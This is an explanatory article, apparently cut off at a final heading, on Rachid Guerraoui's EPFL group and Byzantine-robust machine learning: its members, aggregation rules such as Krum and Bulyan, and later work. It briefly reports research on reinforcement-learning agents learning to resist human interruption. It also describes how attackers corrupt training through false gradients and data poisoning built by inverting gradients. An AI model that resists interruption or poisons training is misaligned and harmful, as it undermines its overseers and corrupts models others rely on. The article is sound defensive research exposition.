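# Rachid Guerraoui's influence on robust machine learning: the EPFL group and its students

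## What problem did Guerraoui's group take on, and who worked on it?

Rachid Guerraoui is a Moroccan-Swiss computer scientist who directs the Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. His field, distributed computing, is the study of how multiple machines can carry out one task together, including when some fail. Since 2017, he and a changing group of students, postdoctoral researchers and other collaborators have applied that field's methods to machine learning. They study how to train an accurate model when some of the contributing machines or people send arbitrary or corrupted updates, a subject known as Byzantine machine learning.

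### Training with a server and workers

A machine learning model contains a long list of numbers, its parameters, which determine its answers. Training searches for parameters that make the model's error small. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small sample of data and computes the gradient, a vector pointing in the direction that increases the error fastest. It then moves the parameters a small step the opposite way and repeats with a new sample.

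Engineers have long split this work across machines. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the preprint that opened the group's work on the subject, mention the 16,000 processors that Google reportedly used in 2012 to train an image classifier. In the arrangement they study, one server holds the parameters and n workers do the heavy computing. At the start of each round the server sends the current parameters to every worker. Each worker computes a gradient on its own sample and sends back a vector of d numbers, one for each parameter. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns the n vectors into one, and updates the model:

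xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here xₜ stands for the parameters in round t, Vᵢ for the vector from worker i, F for the aggregation rule and γₜ for the step size. In 2017 F was typically the average or a variant of it. This is sensible when every worker is honest, because each vector is then a noisy estimate of the true gradient and averaging reduces the noise.

A single dishonest worker can break averaging. Suppose an attacker controls one of n workers and wants the server to use a harmful vector U. The attacker sends n times U, minus the sum of the other workers' vectors. The other vectors cancel out, and the average is exactly U. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same trick works against any weighted sum in which every worker has a fixed, non-zero weight.

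The attack requires knowledge of what the other workers sent, which a real attacker may not have, but the authors grant it deliberately. In their model, up to f of the n workers may be hostile, and these workers know the aggregation rule, see every honest vector and coordinate with one another. They cannot take over the server, which the authors assume is reliable. A defence that holds under these assumptions also holds against weaker attackers and accidents. The preprint's examples of what goes wrong in practice are stalled processes and data spread unevenly among the machines.

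### Byzantine failures and the cost of replication

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Leslie Lamport later recalled that he used a story because an earlier puzzle about dining philosophers had drawn so much attention to a problem he considered less important.

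Lamport and colleagues showed that if the generals have only oral messages, the loyal ones can be sure of agreeing if and only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. One traitor among three generals can therefore prevent agreement. If the generals can send written messages that nobody can forge, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. Computer scientists took from this the notion of a Byzantine failure, in which a participant may behave arbitrarily, including lying and colluding with others. The notion covers software bugs as well as deliberate attacks, so engineers who protect a system against Byzantine failures don't have to guess the cause in advance.

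The classical protection is state machine replication. Several machines run the same program on the same inputs, and because correct copies produce identical results, they can outvote a faulty one. This works well for a ledger of payments, where each operation takes little computation, but poorly for training. Three machines that repeat the same computation can outvote one faulty machine among them, but together they do only one machine's work.

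Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to apply replication. In the first, all the machines would agree on a sample of data and each compute the update from it. Every machine would then need all the data and would repeat all the work, which defeats the purpose of sharing the job. In the second, the machines would agree only on which update to apply. This takes little computation, but they could not check that the update was computed from real data, and it might have come from a Byzantine machine. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, a set of slides for an EPFL course, El Mhamdi called replicating the workers "overkill" and accepted replication only for the server, whose task is light.

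A closer precedent came in 2013, when Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy showed how machines can agree on roughly the same point in d-dimensional space despite Byzantine participants. According to El Mhamdi's slides, their method needs a number of workers proportional to f times d, and computation that grows as n to the power d. These requirements are manageable for robots choosing a meeting place, where d is at most three. They are impractical for machine learning, where d is the number of model parameters and can reach ten billion, far more than the number of workers.

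Honest workers all estimate the same gradient, so their vectors scatter around the true value. This made it plausible to protect training with less computation than replication requires, because the server can compare the vectors with one another instead of recomputing them. Krum, the group's first aggregation rule, works this way. Replication recovers the exact result, whereas a statistical comparison only keeps training headed in a useful direction. The original proof also assumed that honest workers draw their data from the same source.

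In the slides, El Mhamdi also used "worker" very broadly to include anything that generates gradients, such as a social media account. On that reading, the theory applies to people who supply data as much as to machines in a data centre, and data poisoning, the corruption of a model through bad training data, is another way for a worker to fail.

### Guerraoui before 2017

By the time of the first preprint, Guerraoui had been working on distributed systems for about twenty-five years. He completed his doctorate in France in 1992, came to EPFL as a postdoctoral researcher, spent periods at HP Labs and MIT, and joined EPFL's computer science faculty in 1999. With co-authors, he studied gossip protocols, in which machines spread information the way people spread rumours, and the minimum information about failures that machines need to reach agreement. He introduced the concept of indulgence,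 which describes algorithms that remain safe even when their assumptions about timing are wrong. He also helped lay the theoretical foundations of transactional memory, a technique that lets parallel programs share data safely. In 2011 he published a textbook on reliable and secure distributed programming with Christian Cachin and Luís Rodrigues, and in 2012 he became a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery.

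Someone with this background would ask of any distributed system what happens when one participant lies. Blanchard and colleagues thought builders of machine learning software had largely not asked this, and the averaging step was an obvious place to start. In 2018 EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre, also traced the new work to Guerraoui's earlier studies of Byzantine behaviour. It presented the research as his project, but institutions usually describe a laboratory head's work this way, so this is weak evidence about who had which idea.

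Guerraoui kept working on his older interests after he took up machine learning. The publication list on EPFL's *Rachid Guerraoui* page has papers on Byzantine agreement, blockchains and shared memory in every year from 2020 to 2025, alongside his papers on machine learning.

### Who did what

Peva Blanchard, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Julien Stainer wrote the 2017 preprint. Their names are in alphabetical order, which doesn't show how much each contributed. Farhadkhani, a later doctoral student, explains on a personal website that the group always lists authors alphabetically and usually marks the lead author as the corresponding one. Theses are a better guide to who did what, because candidates have to describe their own contributions.

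El Mhamdi (2020) names Krum and two successors, Bulyan and Kardam, as the key algorithms in *Robust Distributed Learning*, a thesis with the same title as the slides. A second, smaller part of the thesis treats a neural network as a distributed system and bounds the error when individual neurons or connections fail. The jury included Herlihy, from distributed computing, and Francis Bach and Martin Jaggi, who work on optimisation and machine learning.

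The next thesis is more practical. In *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Sébastien Rouault (2022) removed the assumption that the server is trustworthy, addressed two weaknesses that had left existing aggregation rules open to attack, and released working code for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main machine learning frameworks. He co-founded the company Calicarpa in 2023, according to *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*, his speaker profile for the Swiss Cyber Storm conference.

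Other members of the group had trained elsewhere and were not Guerraoui's students. Lê Nguyên Hoang took a doctorate in Montréal and was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT before EPFL, according to Télécom Paris, his present employer. At EPFL he combined research with science communication. Nirupam Gupta wrote a dissertation at the University of Maryland on privacy in distributed systems and spent two years at Georgetown University. According to his CV, he started as a postdoctoral researcher in Guerraoui's laboratory in 2021. The University of Copenhagen's computer science department later announced his appointment there (DIKU, 2024). Rafael Pinot took a doctorate at PSL University in Paris on randomisation as a route to robustness, and his publication list includes joint papers with Guerraoui from 2021 onwards. Gupta and Pinot later wrote a primer and a textbook on robust machine learning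 with Guerraoui.

Sadegh Farhadkhani joined the group as a doctoral student and defended in November 2025. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (Farhadkhani, 2025) covers both federated learning, where a server trains a model on data that stays on its owners' devices, and learning over networks with no server.

| Person | Role at EPFL | Main contribution | Post or latest work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
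| El Mahdi El Mhamdi | Doctoral student, thesis defended March 2020 | First aggregation rules, including Krum | Professor at École Polytechnique, near Paris |
| Sébastien Rouault | Doctoral student, thesis 2022 | Training without a trusted server; open-source software | Chief technology officer of Calicarpa |
| Lê Nguyên Hoang | Researcher and science communicator, joint papers from 2020 | Links between robust learning and human judgments | Assistant professor at Télécom Paris since 2026 |
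| Nirupam Gupta | Postdoctoral researcher from 2021 | Unified theory of robust aggregation; textbook | Assistant professor at Copenhagen since September 2024 |
| Rafael Pinot | Collaborator, joint papers from 2021 | Unified theory of robust aggregation; textbook | Joint paper with Guerraoui |
| Sadegh Farhadkhani | Doctoral student, thesis defended November 2025 | Robust learning with and without a server | Joint paper with Guerraoui |

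The joint paper in the last two rows is *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026). Gupta is also a co-author, so the collaboration has continued after his move to Denmark.

Several other doctoral students worked on the same questions under Guerraoui. Arsany Guirguis finished a thesis on software support for robust learning in 2022. Youssef Allouah's 2025 thesis covers privacy, robustness and unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Stephan, 2025) examines how much protecting workers' data makes it harder to protect the model from the workers.

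### How the training worked

Most of the teaching seems to have happened through papers that students of different years wrote together. El Mhamdi, who had already graduated, co-wrote a 2021 paper on learning without a server alongside Rouault and Guirguis, who were close to finishing, and Farhadkhani, who had longer to go.

Farhadkhani gives an unusually frank account of how one result came about. Gupta and Pinot had begun a project on momentum, a technique in which workers send a running average of their recent gradients. At a group meeting, Farhadkhani noticed that borrowing a definition of robustness from the 2021 paper would make the approach more general. Farhadkhani then joined the project and proved that almost all existing aggregation rules satisfy the definition. The idea for another paper arose in a discussion with Allouah, who then "did all the heavy lifting". Farhadkhani claims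 a leading role in six of nine listed publications. This is one participant's account, but it suggests that junior members of the laboratory often supplied the central ideas. As far as one can tell from the published record, Guerraoui's role was to direct the laboratory and the theses and to co-author nearly all of the papers.

The group also taught in public. El Mhamdi lectured on the thesis work at EPFL while still a fourth-year doctoral student. Long before that, he and Guerraoui had created Wandida, a collection of freely licensed educational videos on YouTube that was already online in 2014. Hoang ran a much larger YouTube channel, Science4All, which had more than 200,000 subscribers according to the SICT Doctoral School's speaker biography, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. He also co-wrote two popular books in French. He and El Mhamdi published *Le Fabuleux Chantier* in November 2019. According to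 Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, the English version is about the scientific and social challenge of processing information on a large scale. In 2020, Hoang and Guerraoui published *Turing à la plage*, an introduction to artificial intelligence for readers on holiday. Hoang also co-founded Tournesol, a platform for recommending videos.

The group took an early interest in AI safety. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) asked how several agents that learn from rewards can avoid learning to resist human interruption. For example, a self-driving car might learn that it can make the driver in front afraid to brake by following closely. The researchers linked this problem to their main subject by treating the person who interrupts as possibly Byzantine, so a safely interruptible agent must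 learn properly even under the worst possible pattern of interruptions.

### A second generation

El Mhamdi now supervises his own students. After EPFL he held posts at École Polytechnique and Google. In May 2026, École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* reported that he and Micah Goldblum of Columbia University had begun joint projects on AI safety and on training algorithms for large language models.

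Wassim Bouaziz, one of El Mhamdi's doctoral students, worked on ways to hide information in training data, for harm or for protection. In one paper, Bouaziz, Nicolas Usunier and El Mhamdi turn attacks on gradients into data poisoning, which approaches the Byzantine problem from the attacker's side. In another, the same three use harmless poisoning to mark a dataset so that its owner can test whether somebody trained a model on it.

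Bouaziz joined the safety team of Mistral, the French AI company, in November 2025 and defended the thesis the following month. Bouaziz is linked to the Lausanne group through El Mhamdi, but also had three other advisers and did part of the doctorate at Meta.

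## How did the group's methods for untrustworthy workers develop?

Between 2017 and 2026, the group and its former members proposed a series of replacements for averaging, most of which addressed a weakness that someone had found in an earlier one. The server needed a nonlinear rule because a Byzantine worker can cancel out the other workers in any fixed weighted sum by adjusting for the weights.

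### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues showed that the obvious rule, picking the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. If two collude, one can send a vector very far away, which drags the average of all the vectors towards it, and the other can send that average. The server then picks the average because it minimises the sum of squared distances. Examining every group of n − f vectors and keeping the tightest is safer, but the number of groups grows exponentially.

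Krum, which the group named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, is a compromise between these ideas. The server scores each vector by adding up the squared distances from it to the n − f − 2 other vectors nearest to it. It then updates the model with the lowest-scoring vector and ignores the rest.

Take a model with a single parameter, seven workers and f = 2. Five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two attackers send −100. The average is about −27.8, which would push the parameter a long way in the wrong direction. Under Krum, each value's score depends on its three nearest neighbours:

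| Value sent | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| −100 (each attacker) | −100, 0.7, 0.9 | about 20,321 |

Krum picks 0.9, close to the honest average of 1.02. If the attackers collude, with one sending −100 and the other −15.8 (the average of all seven values), the simpler rule picks −15.8. Krum gives that value a score of about 835 and still picks 0.9.

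Krum can select a Byzantine vector, and the proof deals mainly with this case. Each honest vector's score leaves out the f + 1 vectors farthest from it. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and every vector that counts towards the score is at least as close as that one. Honest scores are therefore low whenever honest vectors lie close together. A Byzantine vector can only get a lower score by lying close to honest vectors too, which limits the harm it can do. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n so that the selected vector has at least one honest neighbour.

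The server's work grows as n² · (d + log n), so for a fixed number of workers it grows only linearly with the number of parameters, d. But the guarantee holds only if honest workers draw their data independently from the same distribution and their noise is small compared with the gradient. With seven workers and f = 2, the formula in the preprint requires the gradient to be more than seven times as long as the typical noise. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example above, where the honest values average 1.02 with a standard deviation of about 0.26, although Krum still chooses well there.

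*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) presented Krum to the machine learning community at the NIPS conference. The noise condition also meant that Blanchard and colleagues could prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small. Gradients shrink as a model approaches a flat part of the error landscape, but the noise may not. They did not yet know whether the flat region would contain a good model.

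### Bulyan

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault identified a weakness in rules that compare whole vectors by distance. Honest gradients differ a little in every coordinate, and across millions of coordinates these differences add up to a large distance. An attacker can match the honest average in every coordinate but one, change that one by a large amount, and still be no farther away than an honest gradient.

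A rough calculation shows how far an attacker can shift one coordinate without standing out by distance. If honest values vary by σ in each coordinate, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2dσ², where d is the number of coordinates. An attacker who copies the honest average and shifts one coordinate by Δ is at a squared distance of about dσ² + Δ² from an honest vector. This is no farther than another honest vector would be, as long as Δ is at most σ√d. In a model with a million parameters, the attacker can therefore shift a coordinate by a thousand times its normal variation.

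The group's remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each coordinate. The server runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the winning vector from the pool to a shortlist, until the shortlist holds n − 2f vectors. Then, for each coordinate, it finds the median of the shortlisted values, drops the 2f values farthest from it and averages the rest. A vector with one absurd coordinate may get onto the shortlist, but the server then drops the absurd value because it is far from the median. This reduces how far the attacker can shift each coordinate to the order of 1/√d.

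Bulyan needs more honest workers than Krum does. With n workers, f of them Byzantine, it drops 2f values from a shortlist of n − 2f. The method requires at least three of the remaining n − 4f values, so n ≥ 4f + 3. With 19 workers, Krum tolerates eight Byzantine ones and Bulyan tolerates four. The group later called Krum's guarantee "weak" resilience, meaning that training converges somewhere, and Bulyan's "strong", meaning that every coordinate of the update also stays close to an honest worker's value.

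### "A Little Is Enough" and the use of momentum

About a year after Bulyan became public, three researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel defeated it and every other defence they examined, including Krum. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) argued that earlier work had wrongly assumed an attacker must make large changes. Their attack used small, well-chosen ones. With 20% of the workers corrupt, it cut accuracy by 50% for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes.

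A fifth of the workers is within the share that Bulyan is supposed to tolerate, so the number of attackers doesn't explain the failure. The group's reply appeared as a preprint in February 2020 and at a conference the following year. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) traced the problem to the noise condition, which dated back to Krum. When honest vectors are widely scattered relative to the length of the gradient, a harmful vector can go undetected among them.

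They proposed that each worker send its momentum instead of its latest gradient:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + gₜ

Here gₜ is the new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1, so older gradients fade. The noise in successive gradients is partly independent and tends to cancel, while the underlying direction accumulates. If β is 0.9 and the true gradient stays the same for many rounds, the variance of what a worker sends rises about fivefold and the squared length of the signal rises a hundredfold, so the ratio of variance to squared signal length falls by a factor of 19. In practice the gain is smaller because the gradient changes as the model does.

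It matters that the workers keep the running total themselves. If the server used plain averaging, it could keep the total instead and get the same result, because both operations are sums. But a non-linear rule such as Krum makes the server choose among the vectors before it adds anything up, and at that point noise can still hide the attacker's vectors.

El Mhamdi and his co-authors tested the idea on 736 training configurations, covering two recent attacks and six defences, and ran each one five times. Where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum always raised it again, recovering at least 20% in more than 60% of these cases and less in the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (November 2026) still uses the idea in a newer training method, in which the server applies a robust aggregation rule to the workers' momentum vectors.

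### Working systems and untrusted servers

In *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues used software built on TensorFlow to measure the resources needed to run aggregation rules, which proofs about the rules don't establish. They first had to patch TensorFlow, which let any machine in a cluster run operations on any other. A Byzantine worker could therefore bypass the aggregation rule and overwrite the model directly. The patch made the server refuse such commands.

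They then measured how much the protection slowed training when no worker was attacking, using one server and 19 workers to train a network of 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Ordinary TensorFlow took three minutes and nine seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. AggregaThor took 19% longer with MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several low-scoring vectors, and 43% longer with Bulyan. Some of the slowdown came from the framework itself, which was 7% slower than TensorFlow even when it only averaged. The relative slowdown should be smaller for larger models, because computing gradients takes up more of their training time. When one worker sent corrupted data in a test, ordinary training failed and AggregaThor's proceeded almost normally.

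In the paper, Damaskinos and colleagues suggested that MultiKrum alone might be enough against attackers with ordinary resources, since they estimated that finding a harmful vector in a billion-parameter model would take about 10²⁰ operations per step. An attack from the same year by Baruch and colleagues undermined this judgment because it required no such search.

AggregaThor also required a trustworthy server. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Guirguis, Hoang and Rouault, 2020) dropped that requirement. Several servers each hold a copy of the model, and up to a third of the servers and a third of the workers may be Byzantine, even if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Honest servers may receive messages from different workers, so their copies drift apart. Taking the coordinate-by-coordinate median of the copies brings them back together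 and limits a Byzantine server's influence.

Garfield, a library that followed in 2021, brought these arrangements to TensorFlow and PyTorch, along with one in which machines train together without a server. Its developers found that the extra communication added more overhead than the aggregation. For an engineer, the number of machines exchanging vectors therefore matters more than the choice between Krum and Bulyan.

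### A common measure of robustness

By this time the field had many rules, but they were hard to compare because researchers had proved them safe under different assumptions, some of them unrealistic. It helped to treat robust training as a cleaner problem, estimating the average of the honest vectors when some of the vectors are false. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, credit the group's 2021 paper on learning without a server with showing that the two problems are equivalent. Farhadkhani, Gupta and Pinot then combined robust averaging at the server with momentum at the workers, and proved results using only standard assumptions about training.

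In the form that the group adopted in 2023, a rule F is robust with coefficient κ if, for every possible set S of n − f honest vectors,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S. In words, the squared error may be at most κ times the honest vectors' own spread. If the honest workers agree exactly, the server must return their common answer. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know who is honest.

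No rule can make κ zero, as a small example shows. Suppose five of seven workers send 0 and two send 1, and at most two are Byzantine, but the server has no way to identify them. If the two that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest workers have zero spread, so the server must output 0. If two of those that sent 0 are Byzantine instead, the honest average is 0.4, and an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.16 against an honest spread of 0.24. κ must therefore be at least two-thirds. In general, with n workers of which up to f are Byzantine, κ is at least f/(n − 2f), which grows without limit as the Byzantine share approaches one half.

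Krum is far from this limit when attackers are few, because it returns a single worker's vector, which leaves some error even if almost every worker is honest. In 2023 Allouah, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Gupta, Pinot and Stephan proposed nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying any rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself. In the example with seven workers, the five nearest values to each honest value are the five honest ones, so all five become 1.02. Each −100 becomes about −39.5, because its five nearest values include three honest ones. Krum then returns 1.02, the exact honest average. Real data rarely gives an exact result, but for Krum and several other standard rules, mixing lowers κ to the same order as the theoretical limit.

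Mixing is most useful when honest workers have different data, as hospitals or phone users do. This heterogeneity undermines Krum's original assumption and limits what any method can achieve. Researchers usually describe it with two numbers, G and B, such that the average squared difference between the honest workers' true gradients and their average g is at most G² + B²‖g‖². The first term allows a fixed amount of disagreement, and the second allows more as the average gradient grows.

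The definition of κ then gives a permitted squared error of κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). If κB² reaches 1, the error can be as large as the gradient itself, and the server can no longer be sure that it is moving downhill. Putting in the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), gives the point at which this happens:

f/n = 1/(2 + B²)

In another 2023 paper, Allouah, Guerraoui, Gupta, Pinot and Geovani Rizk proved that this is the breakdown point, the Byzantine share from which no method can guarantee accuracy. It is the usual one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1, and one sixth when B is 2. A system designer who plans for just under half of the participants to be hostile may therefore have no guarantee for the data being used. Even below the breakdown point, the fixed disagreement G leaves an error that longer training can't remove.

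### MultiKrum in 2026

The new measure also made it possible to settle an old question about Krum. Krum uses only one vector per round, so in the absence of an attack it may need up to n times as many steps as averaging. The 2017 preprint mentioned that averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores would be an improvement, but did not prove that this was resilient. Engineers came to prefer this version, called MultiKrum, because it worked better in experiments.

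The 2026 paper on it is by Gilles Bareilles, Bouaziz, Julien Fageot and El Mhamdi, without Guerraoui. They define a rule's coefficient as the smallest κ for which the inequality always holds, and prove upper and lower bounds on it for both Krum and MultiKrum. They call this the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but it is the first only under the newer definition. The supplement to the AggregaThor paper and *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) had already offered proofs of weak resilience. The newer property is stronger, since it implies the kind of resilience that the original Krum paper defined.

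The upper bound for Krum improves only slightly, from 6 to about 5.83 times (n − f)/(n − 2f). The result for MultiKrum is more useful. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and the 90 lowest-scoring vectors averaged, the formulas give a coefficient between 0.5 and about 2.6 for MultiKrum, and between about 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that MultiKrum is better in this case, but they fit what engineers had observed. Finding the corresponding coefficients for other common rules, including the coordinate-wise median, is still an open problem.

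## How did Byzantine machine learning spread, and what has been said against it?

Researchers elsewhere had begun to study learning with untrustworthy machines before Guerraoui's group proposed Krum. By 2015, Jiashi Feng, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor had suggested splitting a dataset among machines, letting each one fit a model, and combining the models with a kind of median so that a few corrupt ones would do little harm. Around the same time, Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya studied networks of agents that each hold a private cost function and try to minimise the average of these functions. They proved that if some agents are Byzantine, the honest ones can't be sure of minimising the average of their own functions, only a weighted average in which a few of those functions may have zero weight.

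Su then worked on gradient descent with Yudong Chen and Jiaming Xu. They released their method within months of the Krum preprint in 2017. The server divides the workers into groups, averages the gradients in each group, and takes the geometric median of these averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. In 2018 Dong Yin and co-authors worked out how quickly the error shrinks with more data under two simpler rules. One takes the median of each coordinate, and the other, the trimmed mean, drops the extreme values and averages the rest.

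Guerraoui's group therefore shares the credit for founding the field. The proof in its first paper, unlike the one in Chen, Su and Xu's, did not assume a convex error landscape (a bowl shape with no false bottoms). Neural networks don't have convex landscapes, so this made the theory relevant to them, at least in principle.

Martin Jaggi, who sat on El Mhamdi's thesis jury, leads a separate group at EPFL that also worked on the problem. In 2021 Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Jaggi showed that attackers can defeat rules applied to each round separately by spreading small distortions over many rounds. They too recommended using momentum at the workers.

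### Uptake since 2022

Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, who worked at universities and companies in Algeria and France, surveyed the field in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) and found only one earlier overview. Their survey covers filtering schemes such as Krum, methods that use blockchains, and coding schemes, which give workers overlapping tasks so that the server can catch errors. Coding schemes bring back some of the replication that the Lausanne group had rejected as using too many resources.

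More recent authors use Krum as a standard baseline. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) tested their own method against Krum, MultiKrum and an averaging rule by El Mhamdi and co-authors. They also proved that Krum's output gives no bounded approximation of the geometric median of the honest vectors. This criticism is limited, because Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to approximate the average, not the median. The new method's approximation is bounded by a factor of 2√d, but that factor is 2,000 for a model with a million parameters. In experiments with ten participants, one of them an attacker, the new method kept accuracy above 78% in every setting.

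In *GISKARD*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) adopted the group's 2023 definition of robustness, which uses the coefficient κ, as the property an aggregation rule should ideally have. Their system lets up to a million participants train a model without a server and without revealing their individual updates. To find the median of each coordinate, small committees repeatedly count, in encrypted form, how many participants have a value below some threshold, add a little noise to the total, and use the result to halve the range that must contain the median. The method tolerates up to a quarter of participants being Byzantine, and it cuts the heaviest communication load on any participant almost a thousandfold compared with the closest rival.

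Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot wrote introductions to this literature for newcomers. Their 2023 primer, *Byzantine Machine Learning*, evaluates every method by the same criteria: the share of workers that can be Byzantine before the method fails, the error they can cause below that share, and the number of gradients the honest workers must compute to reach a given accuracy. These criteria make it harder to present a rule as safe just because training converges to some model. Their 2024 textbook, *Robust Machine Learning*, starts with learning on one computer and covers federated learning before introducing Byzantine workers and the limits on what any method can achieve.

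### Do real workers send arbitrary gradients?

Critics object that few real systems face the attacker assumed in the theory, who knows everything and can send any vector. A company that trains a model in its own data centre owns all the workers. In federated learning the workers may be customers' phones, and an attacker would have to take over the training software on many of them. In 2022 Virat Shejwalkar and co-authors examined federated learning under the conditions companies face in practice and concluded that it is highly robust even with simple defences that need little computation, largely because an attacker would control only a tiny share of the devices.

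In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues replied that an attacker may not need to send false gradients, because false data can do the same damage and anyone with an account on a platform can supply it. Five years after Krum, they called their result "the first practically compelling argument" for protecting learning against gradient attacks. A note on the first page lists Farhadkhani, Lê Nguyên Hoang and Oscar Villemaud, but not Guerraoui, as equal contributors.

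Their theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user has a personal model and a shared global model links them. Training minimises

Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σₙ R(ρ, θₙ)

Here θₙ is user n's personal model, Dₙ is that user's data and ρ is the global model. Lₙ measures how badly the personal model fits the data, and R grows as the personal model moves away from the global one. In each round, a user sends the server a gradient that pulls the global model towards the user's own. According to the theorem, if an attacker can steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients, there is also a dataset that steers it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the converse holds too.

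The proof uses a fake personal model. If the attacker's false gradients settle into a constant pull, a fixed fake model would exert the same pull. The attacker therefore invents data that fits this model and supplies enough of it for the system to learn it as the attacker's personal model.

The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Each Lₙ is convex.
- The server uses a constant step size.
- The false gradients converge.
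- Any user who supplies enough honest data will, with high probability, get a personal model close to the one they want, whatever the other users do.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression offer the guarantee in the last item. This guarantee is attractive for honest users, but the attacker exploits it. Because the amount of data that counts as "enough" has no fixed limit, a platform that caps how much each user can contribute may be safer than the theorem suggests.

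The analysis also led to a simple defence. If R is the squared distance between the two models, an attacker with a sufficiently extreme fake model can pull as hard as they like. Setting R to the unsquared distance multiplied by a constant λ limits each user's pull to λ. In experiments, a smoothed version of this change stopped the attacker from manipulating the global model at will.

### From convex models to neural networks

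In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, which first circulated in 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues asked whether a defence against arbitrary gradients is overkill when the real danger is bad data. They first proved that if f of n workers hold poisoned data, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an error below the order of

(f/n) · G²/μ

where G² limits how much the honest workers' gradients differ and μ describes how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. They then showed that momentum at the workers, combined with a trimmed mean at the server, reaches the same order of error even against fully Byzantine workers. In this setting a designer who prepares only for bad data gains at most a constant factor.

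The result also lets researchers compare two ways of distributing the same amount of poisoned data. An attacker might corrupt all the records at a tenth of the hospitals in a network, or a tenth of the records at every hospital. The first does more harm if records vary more between hospitals than within each one, which is common.

These proofs assume that the error landscape is flat only at its minimum, which is not guaranteed for neural networks. They also compare one kind of attack with another, but do not show how much the defence harms learning when nobody attacks. A trimmed mean still discards honest outliers in that case, so the harm is constant in a system whose participants differ a lot.

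Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested neural networks directly. They adapted a technique from privacy research, in which an eavesdropper reconstructs a training image from the gradient it produced. In their version, the attacker computes a harmful gradient, then adjusts an image's pixels until it produces a similar gradient. An exact match may not exist, because a small colour image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust and the model has far more parameters.

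On CIFAR-10, poisoned images that made up 1% of the training batches ruined three out of four runs using plain gradient descent with averaging. Accuracy also fell drastically with MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% poisoned images, when they made up 5% of each batch. The successful attack imitated *A Little Is Enough*. MultiKrum let through 91% of that attack's images, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for two cruder attacks.

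The attack failed to disable models trained with Adam, a popular method that rescales each update. Even with 20% poisoned data, their best accuracy fell only from about 67% to 62%, although reaching it took 22 passes through the data instead of four. When 1% of the workers sent the false gradients directly, the same models were reduced to random guessing. The data attack also requires the attacker to see the model's parameters and insert new images at every step, which hardly any outsider could do. Bouaziz and colleagues showed that bad data can wreck a neural network, but their experiments also support the critics, since the data attack was weaker than sending false gradients and still needed unusual access.

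Byzantine defences therefore make most sense where strangers contribute updates or data, and least sense in a data centre with a single owner.

### *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*

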